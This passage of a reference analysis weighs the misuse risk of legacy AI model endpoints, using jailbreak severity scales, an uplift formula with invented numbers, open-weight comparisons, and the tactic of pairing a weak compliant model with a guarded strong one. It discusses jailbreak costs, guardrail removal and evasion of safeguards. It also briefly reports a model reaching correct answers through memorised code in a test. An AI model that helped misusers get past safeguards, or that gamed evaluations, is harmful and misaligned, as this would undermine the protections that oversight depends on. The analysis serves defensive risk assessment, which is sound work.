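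Some safeguard layers are easier than others to move to older models. A classifier that reads the text of requests and answers can screen almost any model. But OpenAI has also equipped Sol and Terra with activation classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals as it writes an answer and can stop it. These classifiers are specific to each model, so OpenAI would have to train new ones for GPT-4o.

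An old model should be easier to protect in one respect. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is much weaker, but a 2026 classifier monitoring a 2024 model is unlikely to be much weaker.

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT in August 2026, it gave the new versions the same outer safeguards as the July versions, which people still used in Codex, its coding tool. The versions are only about a month apart, though, so this isn't much evidence about models that are two years old.

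OpenAI has also come close to promising that it will keep an ageing model's safeguards current. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it commits to automated red teaming throughout the model's deployment and to reproducing, fixing and retesting any jailbreaks that people report. Taken literally, this commitment would last until OpenAI shuts the model down, including any time it spends as a legacy model. It covers only the GPT-5.6 family, and its value will depend on how hard OpenAI keeps looking for jailbreaks once most customers have moved to newer models. Anthropic's July article on cyber blocking was less specific about which models it covered.

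Updating an old model's safeguards can also inconvenience its customers, because a stricter classifier can start blocking harmless requests that used to work. GPT-5.6 users whose requests are held up can retry on Luna, but a customer already using the oldest model on sale might have no fallback model.

Clymer and colleagues would require the developer to keep testing for as long as it serves the model, and to correct a dangerous weakness within a month. They chose a month arbitrarily but checked it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because a novice's project takes a long time. A developer that had stopped testing an old endpoint could let all three months pass without noticing the jailbreak. A month would be too slow for misuse that takes only days. If the developer can't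 repair the safeguards, the last resort is to restrict access, which for a legacy model might just mean shutting it down earlier than planned.

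## Combining capability and safeguards in one estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to shut an old model down early has to weigh how much the model could help a misuser against how hard that help is to get. A strong model behind strong safeguards can carry the same risk as a weak model behind weak ones, so measuring capability or safeguards alone is not enough. Anthropic has drafted a scale that combines the two for a single jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues combine them for a whole deployment in a formula for expected harm per year.

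### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
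- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

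Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. The other two axes roughly correspond to evasion cost, since a jailbreak that is public and easy to use takes the next misuser almost no effort.

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however public, broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two of Anthropic's examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A bypass that produces a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard database attack taught in many tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

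This rule applies the numbered argument to one jailbreak. If anyone can paste a known prompt into Claude Opus 4.5 and get a list of flaws that every scanner already detects, the old model's weak refusals add nothing to the score.

The exception has a good mathematical reason, although Anthropic doesn't state it. When each extra point means a several-fold increase, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and ten times as easy to find is therefore a hundred times as serious. By the same logic, a useless jailbreak should have a seriousness of zero, which no ordinary score on such a scale can represent. Without the exception, it would still gain points for being widely known.

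Other scales can give a high score to a jailbreak that produces only harmless answers. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A quarter of the score depends on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of subjects and 30% on how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject therefore scores 7 even if the answers are harmless. The formula also has no term for what an attacker could get elsewhere. That makes sense for ranking bugs to fix, but a high score is weak evidence of how much harm an old model adds.

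#### Who decides that the gain is zero

So much depends on whether a bypass rates zero that the choice of baseline becomes the main point of dispute. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, in June, counted "other, weaker AI models" among the attacker's existing tools. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do what the Fable 5 bypass did, so the bypass would presumably have rated CJS-0. But government officials considered it serious enough to take the model off the market.

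Anthropic would also be grading jailbreaks of its own products. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many companies' models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he says that companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings, and that they alone decide when to update their safeguards. Anthropic could easily contest a jailbreak's severity by giving it a zero on the first axis.

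Anthropic lets reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak produces a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. It is unclear whether they could raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero. This matters for old models because a weak model's help may be worthless alone but useful as one step in an attack that relies on other tools.

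The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, released a very similar framework in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores four comparable axes from 0 to 3, and capability gain again limits the overall rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little to their capability, because black-market services already sell such attacks. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that the company should handle it through its ordinary policies. CJS-0 can sensibly be read the same way. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

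Both scales cover only cybersecurity. The scam emails that older chatbots readily write would fall outside Anthropic's scale, since the company's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware. Neither scale estimates how many people will try an attack or how much damage a successful one would do, so a CJS level can't be converted into expected harm.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues estimate expected harm by treating an attack as a long project. People give up after different lengths of time, and the longer someone keeps going, the more likely they are to succeed. A helpful model raises the chance of success for a given amount of time, and safeguards use up some of that time. Their formula for the risk in any situation is:

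R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Expected harm per year |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each success, for example in deaths or dollars |
| t | Time that a misuser puts into an attempt |
| f(t) | How common attempts of length t are (a probability density) |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds |

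The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, with each length of attempt counted according to how common it is. Only p(t) changes from one situation to another. Clymer and colleagues use three versions: p_none for a world without the model, p_pre for the model with no safeguards, and p_post for the model with its safeguards. The uplift from deploying the model is then:

U = R_post − R_none

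Clymer and colleagues' second equation, for R_none, contains a mistake. It uses p_pre, the success curve with the unprotected model, where their definitions require p_none. Anyone who copied the equation would subtract the risk from an unprotected model instead of the risk with no model, and any working safeguard would then seem to make the world safer than if the model didn't exist. The calculations below use p_none.

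Safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests a misuser has had answered, Q is the number they would make per month without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time they need to get r requests past the safeguards, which testers estimate using a red team. Suppose the hospital attacker would send 20 requests a month, so 60 requests take three months. If getting those 60 past the safeguards takes another six months, the attacker's chance of success after nine months is the same as it would have been after three months with an unprotected model.

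### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. None of them estimates the risk of a real model.

Let the chance of success after t months be 1 − exp(−kt), where k is roughly the chance of success in each month. Let the time people invest follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 months, so f(t) = (1/6) exp(−t/6). Many people then give up early and a few persist for years. The average chance of success is:

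∫ [1 − exp(−kt)] (1/6) exp(−t/6) dt = 1 − 1/(1 + 6k) = 6k/(1 + 6k)

Suppose k is 0.001 without AI, 0.002 with the old model and 0.010 with the new one, and that people make 100 attempts a year. If neither model has safeguards, the expected number of successes a year is 0.60 without AI, 1.19 with the old model and 5.66 with the new one.

If every useful month of work requires c extra months of evading safeguards, a project of t months contains t/(1 + c) useful months, so k becomes k/(1 + c).

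| Situation | c | k after evasion | Successes per 100 attempts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Old model, no safeguards | 0 | 0.002 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Old model, weak safeguards | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| New model, no safeguards | 0 | 0.010 | 5.66 | 5.06 |
| New model, strong safeguards | 4 | 0.002 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| New model, very strong safeguards | 9 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0 |

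With these numbers, the argument for keeping the old model can work. The old model adds less risk than the new one, even though its safeguards are sixteen times easier to evade (c = 0.25 versus c = 4). The new model's k is five times as high, so to be as safe as the old model, its 1 + c would also have to be five times as high, which requires c = 5.25.

The old model's advantage disappears if the new model's safeguards are good enough. The new model adds nothing once its c, the number of months misusers lose to evasion for each useful month, reaches 9. The old model, with its weaker safeguards, still adds 0.35 successes per 100 attempts. It needs less protection because it is less capable, but its uplift disappears only when its own c reaches 1.

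The example also gives developers a reason to concentrate on the new model. Raising c from 0 to 0.25 removes about 40% of the old model's uplift and only 21% of the new model's, but it prevents 1.08 successes on the new model and 0.23 on the old one. If the same classifier can run on both with little extra work, a developer should use it on both. If each model needs separate work, the developer should start with the new one.

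### One jailbreak or many

A constant c means that evading safeguards keeps taking time throughout the project, as it would if the developer kept blocking each new jailbreak. If nobody updates the endpoint, a misuser who finds a universal jailbreak spends that time only once.

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes a month and using it afterwards takes no extra time. About 85% of attempts last longer than a month, and under an exponential distribution those attempts still have six months left on average. The new model's successes therefore fall only from 5.66 to 4.79. If finding the jailbreak takes seven hours, about what AISI's expert needed for one system's biology safeguards, they fall to 5.62.

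Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable because some misusers are much better than others at getting past safeguards. If half the people who misuse the new model evade its safeguards immediately (c = 0) and the other half have c = 8, the average c is 4, but the expected number of successes is 3.16, compared with 1.19 when everyone has c = 4. The skilled half causes nearly all of these successes. Using the average evasion time can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

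### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They admit some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose conservative numbers.

An opposite error makes very strong safeguards look better than they are. In the example, raising the new model's c to 19 gives 0.30 successes, half the number with no AI. This happens because the equation assumes that misusers send the same requests in the same order and keep trying to get past the safeguards however long it takes. A few might do this, but most would go back to textbooks and search engines. A developer should use the higher of p_post and p_none at each point in time, so that uplift can't fall below zero.

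#### Time as the only channel

In the uplift model, AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack needs, but it could also change the number of attempts, the time people are willing to spend and the damage from a success. If twice as many people tried because the old model was available, the weakly protected model in the example would lead to 1.90 successes a year. Its uplift would be 1.31, almost four times the 0.35 in the table. Uplift could rise in the same way if a chatbot led people to keep trying for an average of twelve months instead of six.

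A new model could also make each success more damaging. The hospital attacker might encrypt one department's records with the old model's help and the whole network with the new model's. Using the same D for both models would then understate the new model's risk. Defences such as good backups can lower D whichever model the attacker uses.

#### Independent attempts

The formula treats attempts as independent, which is doubtful when misusers share jailbreaks. Suppose the new model normally has c = 9 and therefore adds nothing. Then someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and 10 of the year's 100 attempts happen while it works and is free to use. The jailbreak raises the expected number of successes from 0.60 to 1.10, and a test on an ordinary day would miss this increase.

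A leak like this could last much longer for an old model. Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but they assume that it doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model. A widely shared jailbreak might well attract people who wouldn't have bothered before.

#### Harms that need very few requests, or very many

In the formula, a scammer who needs one good email has r = 1, so they spend E(1), perhaps ten minutes, evading the safeguards once, and the rest of the fraud doesn't depend on the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also point out that when a harm can be caused in many ways, a set of test requests is unlikely to cover them all.

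Hacking can have the opposite problem, because the formula assumes that misusers want a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more. That may be reasonable for a novice in a laboratory, who has to do the experiment before asking the next question. But an automated hacking program can use thousands of answers a day, and an attacker running one would benefit from a faster or cheaper model. An old model with a low price and no blocking could be more useful to such an attacker than its k suggests.

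### Replacing the invented numbers

If the same people would misuse either of two models, a and D are the same for both and cancel out of the comparison. When success is rare, the average chance is also close to 6k/(1 + c), so the mean time cancels too and the comparison depends only on k and c. To decide whether an old model is safe in absolute terms, a developer also needs a and D. For rare and catastrophic attacks, a and D have to come largely from expert judgement, because there are few past cases to count.

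To estimate c, the developer would need to measure, over weeks, how many hours misusers lose for each useful answer on the endpoint as customers use it, with its classifiers and account bans running. Public measurements use other units. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes, for 54 models, the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. On the chemical test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts this chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Converting these percentages into c would require knowing how long an attempt takes, whether the answer is useful and whether the same trick works on the next request.

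*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) provides a closer substitute by estimating what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and only $24 for Grok in its weakest subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has up to $30,000, might be able to afford even that, but would have much less left for the attack itself. Because all four were leading models when FAR.AI tested them, the same test on the legacy models that companies still sell would be more useful here.

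The values of k are harder to find, because no published trial appears to compare an old model with both its successor and no AI. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial comes closest for the old model. Its range for a typical task, from 0.74 to 2.62 times the chance of success without AI, includes the doubling in the example. If that range applied to whole projects, the unprotected old model would produce 0.44 to 1.55 successes per 100 attempts, compared with 0.60 without AI, so its uplift could be anything from nothing to 0.95. In this example, better evidence about what the old model adds would narrow the estimate far more than measuring its weak safeguards precisely, since they remove only about 0.2.

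## When an old endpoint is the weakest link

In the worked example, the weakly protected old model adds 0.35 successes per 100 attempts compared with a world without AI. Clymer and colleagues designed their formula for a single assistant, so it compares that assistant only with having no AI. But real misusers have many alternatives. The hospital attacker may have accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI and a model downloaded to a laptop, so closing the Opus 4.5 endpoint would hinder them only if nothing else they could use helped as much.

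The numbered argument has the same gap. Even if the new model's safeguards hold, as premise 4 requires, a misuser can settle for the old model. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 3, especially on what other help is available at the time.

### What closing one endpoint would change

The net risk of an endpoint is the misuse risk that would disappear if its developer closed it and every other option stayed open:

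N(old) = R(all options) − R(all options except the old endpoint)

R is expected harm per year. If every successful attack does the same damage, comparing numbers of successes is enough.

Clymer and colleagues don't model a choice between assistants, so the extension below is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. It assumes that each misuser picks the option with the best chance of success per month after accounting for time lost to evading safeguards. That chance, the effective k, is k/(1 + c). It is 0.001 for the internet alone, 0.002/1.25 = 0.0016 for the old model, and 0.010/(1 + c) for the new one.

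When the new model has c = 4, its effective k is 0.002, higher than the old model's 0.0016, so misusers choose the new model. Closing the old endpoint would change nothing, so its net risk is zero even though its safeguards are sixteen times easier to evade. The new model is the weakest link because it gives misusers the most help for their effort.

When the new model has c = 9, its effective k falls to 0.001, which is no better than the internet, so misusers choose the old model. Closing the old model would cut successes from 0.95 to 0.60 per 100 attempts, so its net risk is 0.35 successes per 100 attempts.

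The old model becomes the better route when k_old/(1 + c_old) is greater than k_new/(1 + c_new), which rearranges to:

(1 + c_new)/(1 + c_old) > k_new/k_old

Misusers switch to the old model once the new model's safeguards, compared with the old model's, slow them down by a bigger factor than its extra ability speeds them up. Here the new model is five times as useful and the old model's 1 + c is 1.25, so they switch when the new model's 1 + c exceeds 5 × 1.25 = 6.25, which means c exceeds 5.25.

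| c on the new model | Misuser's best option | Successes per 100 attempts, old endpoint open | Successes, old endpoint closed | Old endpoint's net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New model | 5.66 | 5.66 | 0 |
| 4 | New model | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 5.25 | Either | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 7 | Old model | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 9 | Old model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 19 | Old model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

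The net risk stops growing at c = 9 because, from that point, misusers who lost the old model would go back to the internet. If people use one option at a time, an old model's net risk can't exceed its uplift over no AI.

The crossover comes much earlier for misuses that need little capability. If a new model is barely better than an old one at writing scam emails, k_new/k_old is close to 1, and almost any improvement in safeguards makes the old model the better route for a scammer.

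### Better safeguards on the new model

Raising the new model's c from 4 to 9 lowers total successes from 1.19 to 0.95 per 100 attempts, but it also raises the old endpoint's net risk from zero to 0.35. The old endpoint now accounts for all the risk that AI still adds. If the developer had also closed it, the total would have fallen to 0.60, so leaving it open cancels about 60% of the benefit of the better safeguards.

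Most of that effort on the new model was wasted. The total doesn't change between c = 5.25 and c = 9 because misusers have already left for the old model. It makes sense to start with the new model, but past the crossover the next hour is better spent on the old one. Raising the old model's c from 0.25 to 1 would eliminate its net risk without any customer losing access to it.

When a developer improves the classifiers on its newest model, it therefore has a reason to recheck its legacy models that week, even though they haven't changed. This is more pressing if its product offers blocked users an older model as a fallback, because misusers then don't have to think of switching themselves.

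Net risk can also mislead when a company sells several old models. Suppose there are two, each with an effective k of 0.0016, and the new model has c = 9. Closing only one changes nothing because misusers move to the other, so each has a net risk of zero, but closing both removes 0.35. A review that took Anthropic's legacy versions of Opus one at a time could therefore clear them all, so it makes more sense to assess all the endpoints that the developer could close or protect together as a group.

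### Open-weight models as the alternative

Another company's closed model can stop being an alternative when that company retires it or improves its safeguards. An open-weight model remains an alternative because its developer can't withdraw it, as AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In the example, an open-weight model with an effective k of 0.0016 would bring the old endpoint's net risk to zero, however good the new model's safeguards were. One with an effective k of 0.0013 would halve it, from 0.35 to 0.18. NBC News's tests included a case like this, in which the jailbreak that worked on o4-mini worked just as reliably on gpt-oss, which anyone could download.

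#### Hacking

The best recent evidence is about hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need an expert, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and got as far as Opus 4.5 in the 32-step network. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

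Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber tests compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. NIST estimates a shorter gap of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Who estimated it | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models in hacking |
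|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 in the 32-step network |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 in the 32-step network |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, cited by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

AISI treats its results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It probably also underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

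GLM-5.3 may be well ahead of Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four and Opus 4.6 in none. Four is a small number, and other tests show a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

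Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws may come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memory wouldn't help much with a hospital's obscure scheduling program, whose code the model has probably never seen. But Irregular had found the same behavior in closed models, so it isn't a reason to think GLM-5.3 trails Opus 4.6 on unfamiliar code.

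GLM-5.3's safeguards are unlikely to offset the risk from its ability. It refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits from the comparison, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

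The old endpoint isn't cheaper either. AISI put the price of a long run in its simulated networks at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### How long an old endpoint matters

These gaps suggest that an old endpoint is the weakest link for hacking misuse for a limited time. That period can start when the developer releases a better-protected successor, and it largely ends when a comparable open-weight model appears. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which automatically blocks cyber requests, in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 followed in June. For about two months between those releases, Opus 4.6 may have been some misusers' best source of help with hacking. Since then, if Anthropic had closed Opus 4.6, they could still have used a free model of about the same ability.

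If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, an eighteen-month-old legacy model adds very little to the risk of hacking, however weak its safeguards. The greater concern is a model that was the best in the world last spring. This is reassuring for developers, because their most recent legacy models usually have the best safeguards of the old ones. Retiring models on a schedule measured in years also does little about hacking, since comparable open-weight models have long been available by the time most models are shut down.

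The old endpoint's net risk is low because an attacker no longer needs it, but that does not make the total risk small. An attacker who uses GLM-5.3 against a hospital does the same damage as if they had used Opus 4.6.

#### Biology

The evidence is thinner in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their biological capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap.

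If RAND's comparison holds, a legacy closed model adds little in biology for anyone able to run an open-weight one. But developers could make open-weight models worse substitutes by filtering their training data, as OpenAI did when it removed some dangerous material from the data for gpt-oss. If this became common and worked, an old closed model trained on unfiltered data would be harder to replace, and its net risk would rise.

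### Novices and well-resourced groups

The effective k depends on the person as well as the model. Suppose again that half of all misusers evade the new model's safeguards immediately (c = 0) and the other half have c = 8. If every misuser had the average c of 4, the old endpoint's net risk would be zero, as in the table above. But the skilled half use the new model, and the unskilled half use the old one because the new model's effective k is only 0.0011 for them. Closing the old endpoint would affect only the unskilled half, cutting total successes from 3.31 to 3.16 per 100 attempts, a net risk of about 0.14.

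Real misusers probably divide in a similar way. Technically skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Such a group has little use for an old endpoint, since it can misuse the new one or run the best open-weight model itself.

Novices can easily get weaker open-weight models. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, and people with little technical knowledge can download versions that others have already altered. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards says people have used it to create more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in the figures sounding large, and most of those downloads surely had nothing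 to do with weapons or hacking.

Getting the full ability of GLM-5.3 without its refusals takes more money. Anthropic spent about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400, on an altered version, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of requests on three standard tests and lost little of its ability. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with up to $30,000, could do this with about 15% of the budget, but would also need the skill. Running the altered model would also take enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

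A novice doesn't need hardware to run Zhipu's models, because Zhipu also sells access to them over the internet. Anthropic calculated that one working attack, which chained together known Chrome flaws, would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Irregular's tests suggest that novices may not need to alter the model for hacking either. However, a company that hosts a model can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

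The net risk from an old endpoint probably comes mostly from people with few skills and little money, who can't get past the newest safeguards and would struggle to run a large model themselves. In Hong and colleagues' trial, such people gained little from AI in laboratory biology.

### Which models misusers have used

The calculation so far assumes that misusers compare their options and pick the best. Some clearly do. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Those hackers wanted a model that would comply, but the one that caught their attention was the newest open-weight release. It was also unusually capable, and the forum posts don't show how much of its appeal came from that and how much from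 being easy to jailbreak.

People with good intentions make the same kind of switch. When defenders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were investigating its July 2026 break-in, closed models blocked some of their requests, so they turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They could have tried an older closed model, so their choice is a small piece of evidence that blocked users may go to open-weight models instead.

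Other cases fit the assumption badly. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026). Anthropic said it had also blocked people who were using its models for cyberattacks and surveillance (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). A state-backed group could run an open-weight model in private, yet these groups sent their requests to a company that monitors for this kind of use.

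One likely reason people misuse newer models instead of older ones with weaker safeguards is that the newer ones are more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a small number of highly trained people could do. Another reason is that much of what a research group asks for looks like ordinary science, and models don't refuse it. Similarly, several of the questions that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 asked ChatGPT were about ordinary matters such as the law on fireworks. Someone whose requests are already being answered has no reason to look for a model with weaker safeguards.

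Company threat reports are also a biased sample. Anthropic can only report people it caught misusing Claude, so its reports leave out those who chose GLM-5.2 or used an old Claude endpoint that nobody was watching closely.

None of these cases shows that a misuser chose an old model because it refused less. Developers' logs record which model answered each request, so OpenAI or Anthropic could count how many of its banned accounts had switched to an older model shortly after a newer one refused. Publishing that count would do more to settle the question than more examples would.

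#### If misusers choose out of habit

Many misusers may use whatever AI tool they already have. Workers in Southeast Asian fraud compounds used ChatGPT for much the same tasks as anyone else who has to write to strangers in a foreign language.

Closing an old endpoint can increase misuse if some misusers stay on it out of habit. Suppose the new model has c = 4, which makes it the better route for misuse, but 20 of the 100 people who attempt misuse stay on the old model out of habit. Total successes are then 1.14. If the developer closes the old endpoint and those 20 people move to the new model, successes rise to 1.19. The old endpoint's net risk is slightly negative because it keeps some misusers on a less useful tool. Closing it is a safe choice only if the new model's safeguards are good enough, which in this example means c above 5.25.

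Retiring an old model also has a small benefit that the formula leaves out. A criminal's program may have the model's name written into it, as ordinary customers' programs often do. Such a program stops working when the developer shuts the model down, though probably only briefly, because somebody can fix it by editing the name.

### Using two models together

The most important exception to the calculation is that a misuser can combine a weak model that complies with a strong model that refuses to get more help than either gives alone.

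Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, provide definitions for this case. A strong model is one with safeguards that refuses harmful requests when someone asks directly. A weak unsafe model answers such requests but is much less capable. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_weak is the share of the tasks the weak model completes when someone asks it directly, and r_attack is the share completed when the attacker also uses the strong model despite its safeguards. The baseline is a compliant model the attacker already has, so Δ measures what the strong model adds. If the weak model can already do the tasks, Δ is close to zero. Brown and colleagues argue that most existing safety tests have this problem, because an internet search or an open-weight model without safeguards is enough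 to solve them.

When misusers combine the old and new models, the old model's net risk can exceed its uplift over no AI, so the earlier rule no longer holds. In the example with c = 9, misusers get 0.60 successes per 100 attempts from the new model and 0.95 from the old one. If using both raises the effective k to 0.003, they get 1.77. Closing the old endpoint would then cut successes to 0.60, so the old model's net risk would be 1.17, more than three times the 0.35 it would be if misusers used only one model.

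This would be a serious problem for the numbered argument if only an old endpoint could serve as the weak model, but usually other models can too. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker runs the weak model on their own computer, and they used small open-weight models for it. If a downloaded model does the job as well as GPT-4o would, the attacker can still use the combination after GPT-4o is closed, so GPT-4o's net risk is zero again. The old endpoint matters here only when it is noticeably better than anything the misuser can download, so the question again depends on the open-weight lag.

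Combined use strengthens the case for monitoring old endpoints. Safeguards that judge one request at a time can miss misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, and Brown and colleagues found some promise in defences that look at an account's history. If a misuser uses both a company's newest model and an old one from the same account, that history is complete only if the monitoring covers both. If the second model runs on the misuser's own machine, no company can see all of the requests.

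### The conditions

An old endpoint is the weakest link for a particular misuser and a particular kind of harm when all of these are true:

- The old model can give useful help with the task, using today's agent software and not just what existed when the developer tested it.
- For every stronger model on sale, including other companies' models, the safeguards slow this misuser down by more than the extra ability speeds them up.
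- No open-weight model that the misuser can run or rent, with whatever refusals remain, helps as much. In hacking, this has recently stopped being true about four to seven months after a closed model's release.
- No other legacy endpoint is just as good. If one is, the group is the weakest link and closing a single member does nothing.
- The misuser can get an account on the endpoint and thinks of using it.

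If the misuser combines models, the second and third conditions change. The old model then matters only if it adds something to a guarded model that a downloaded model couldn't.
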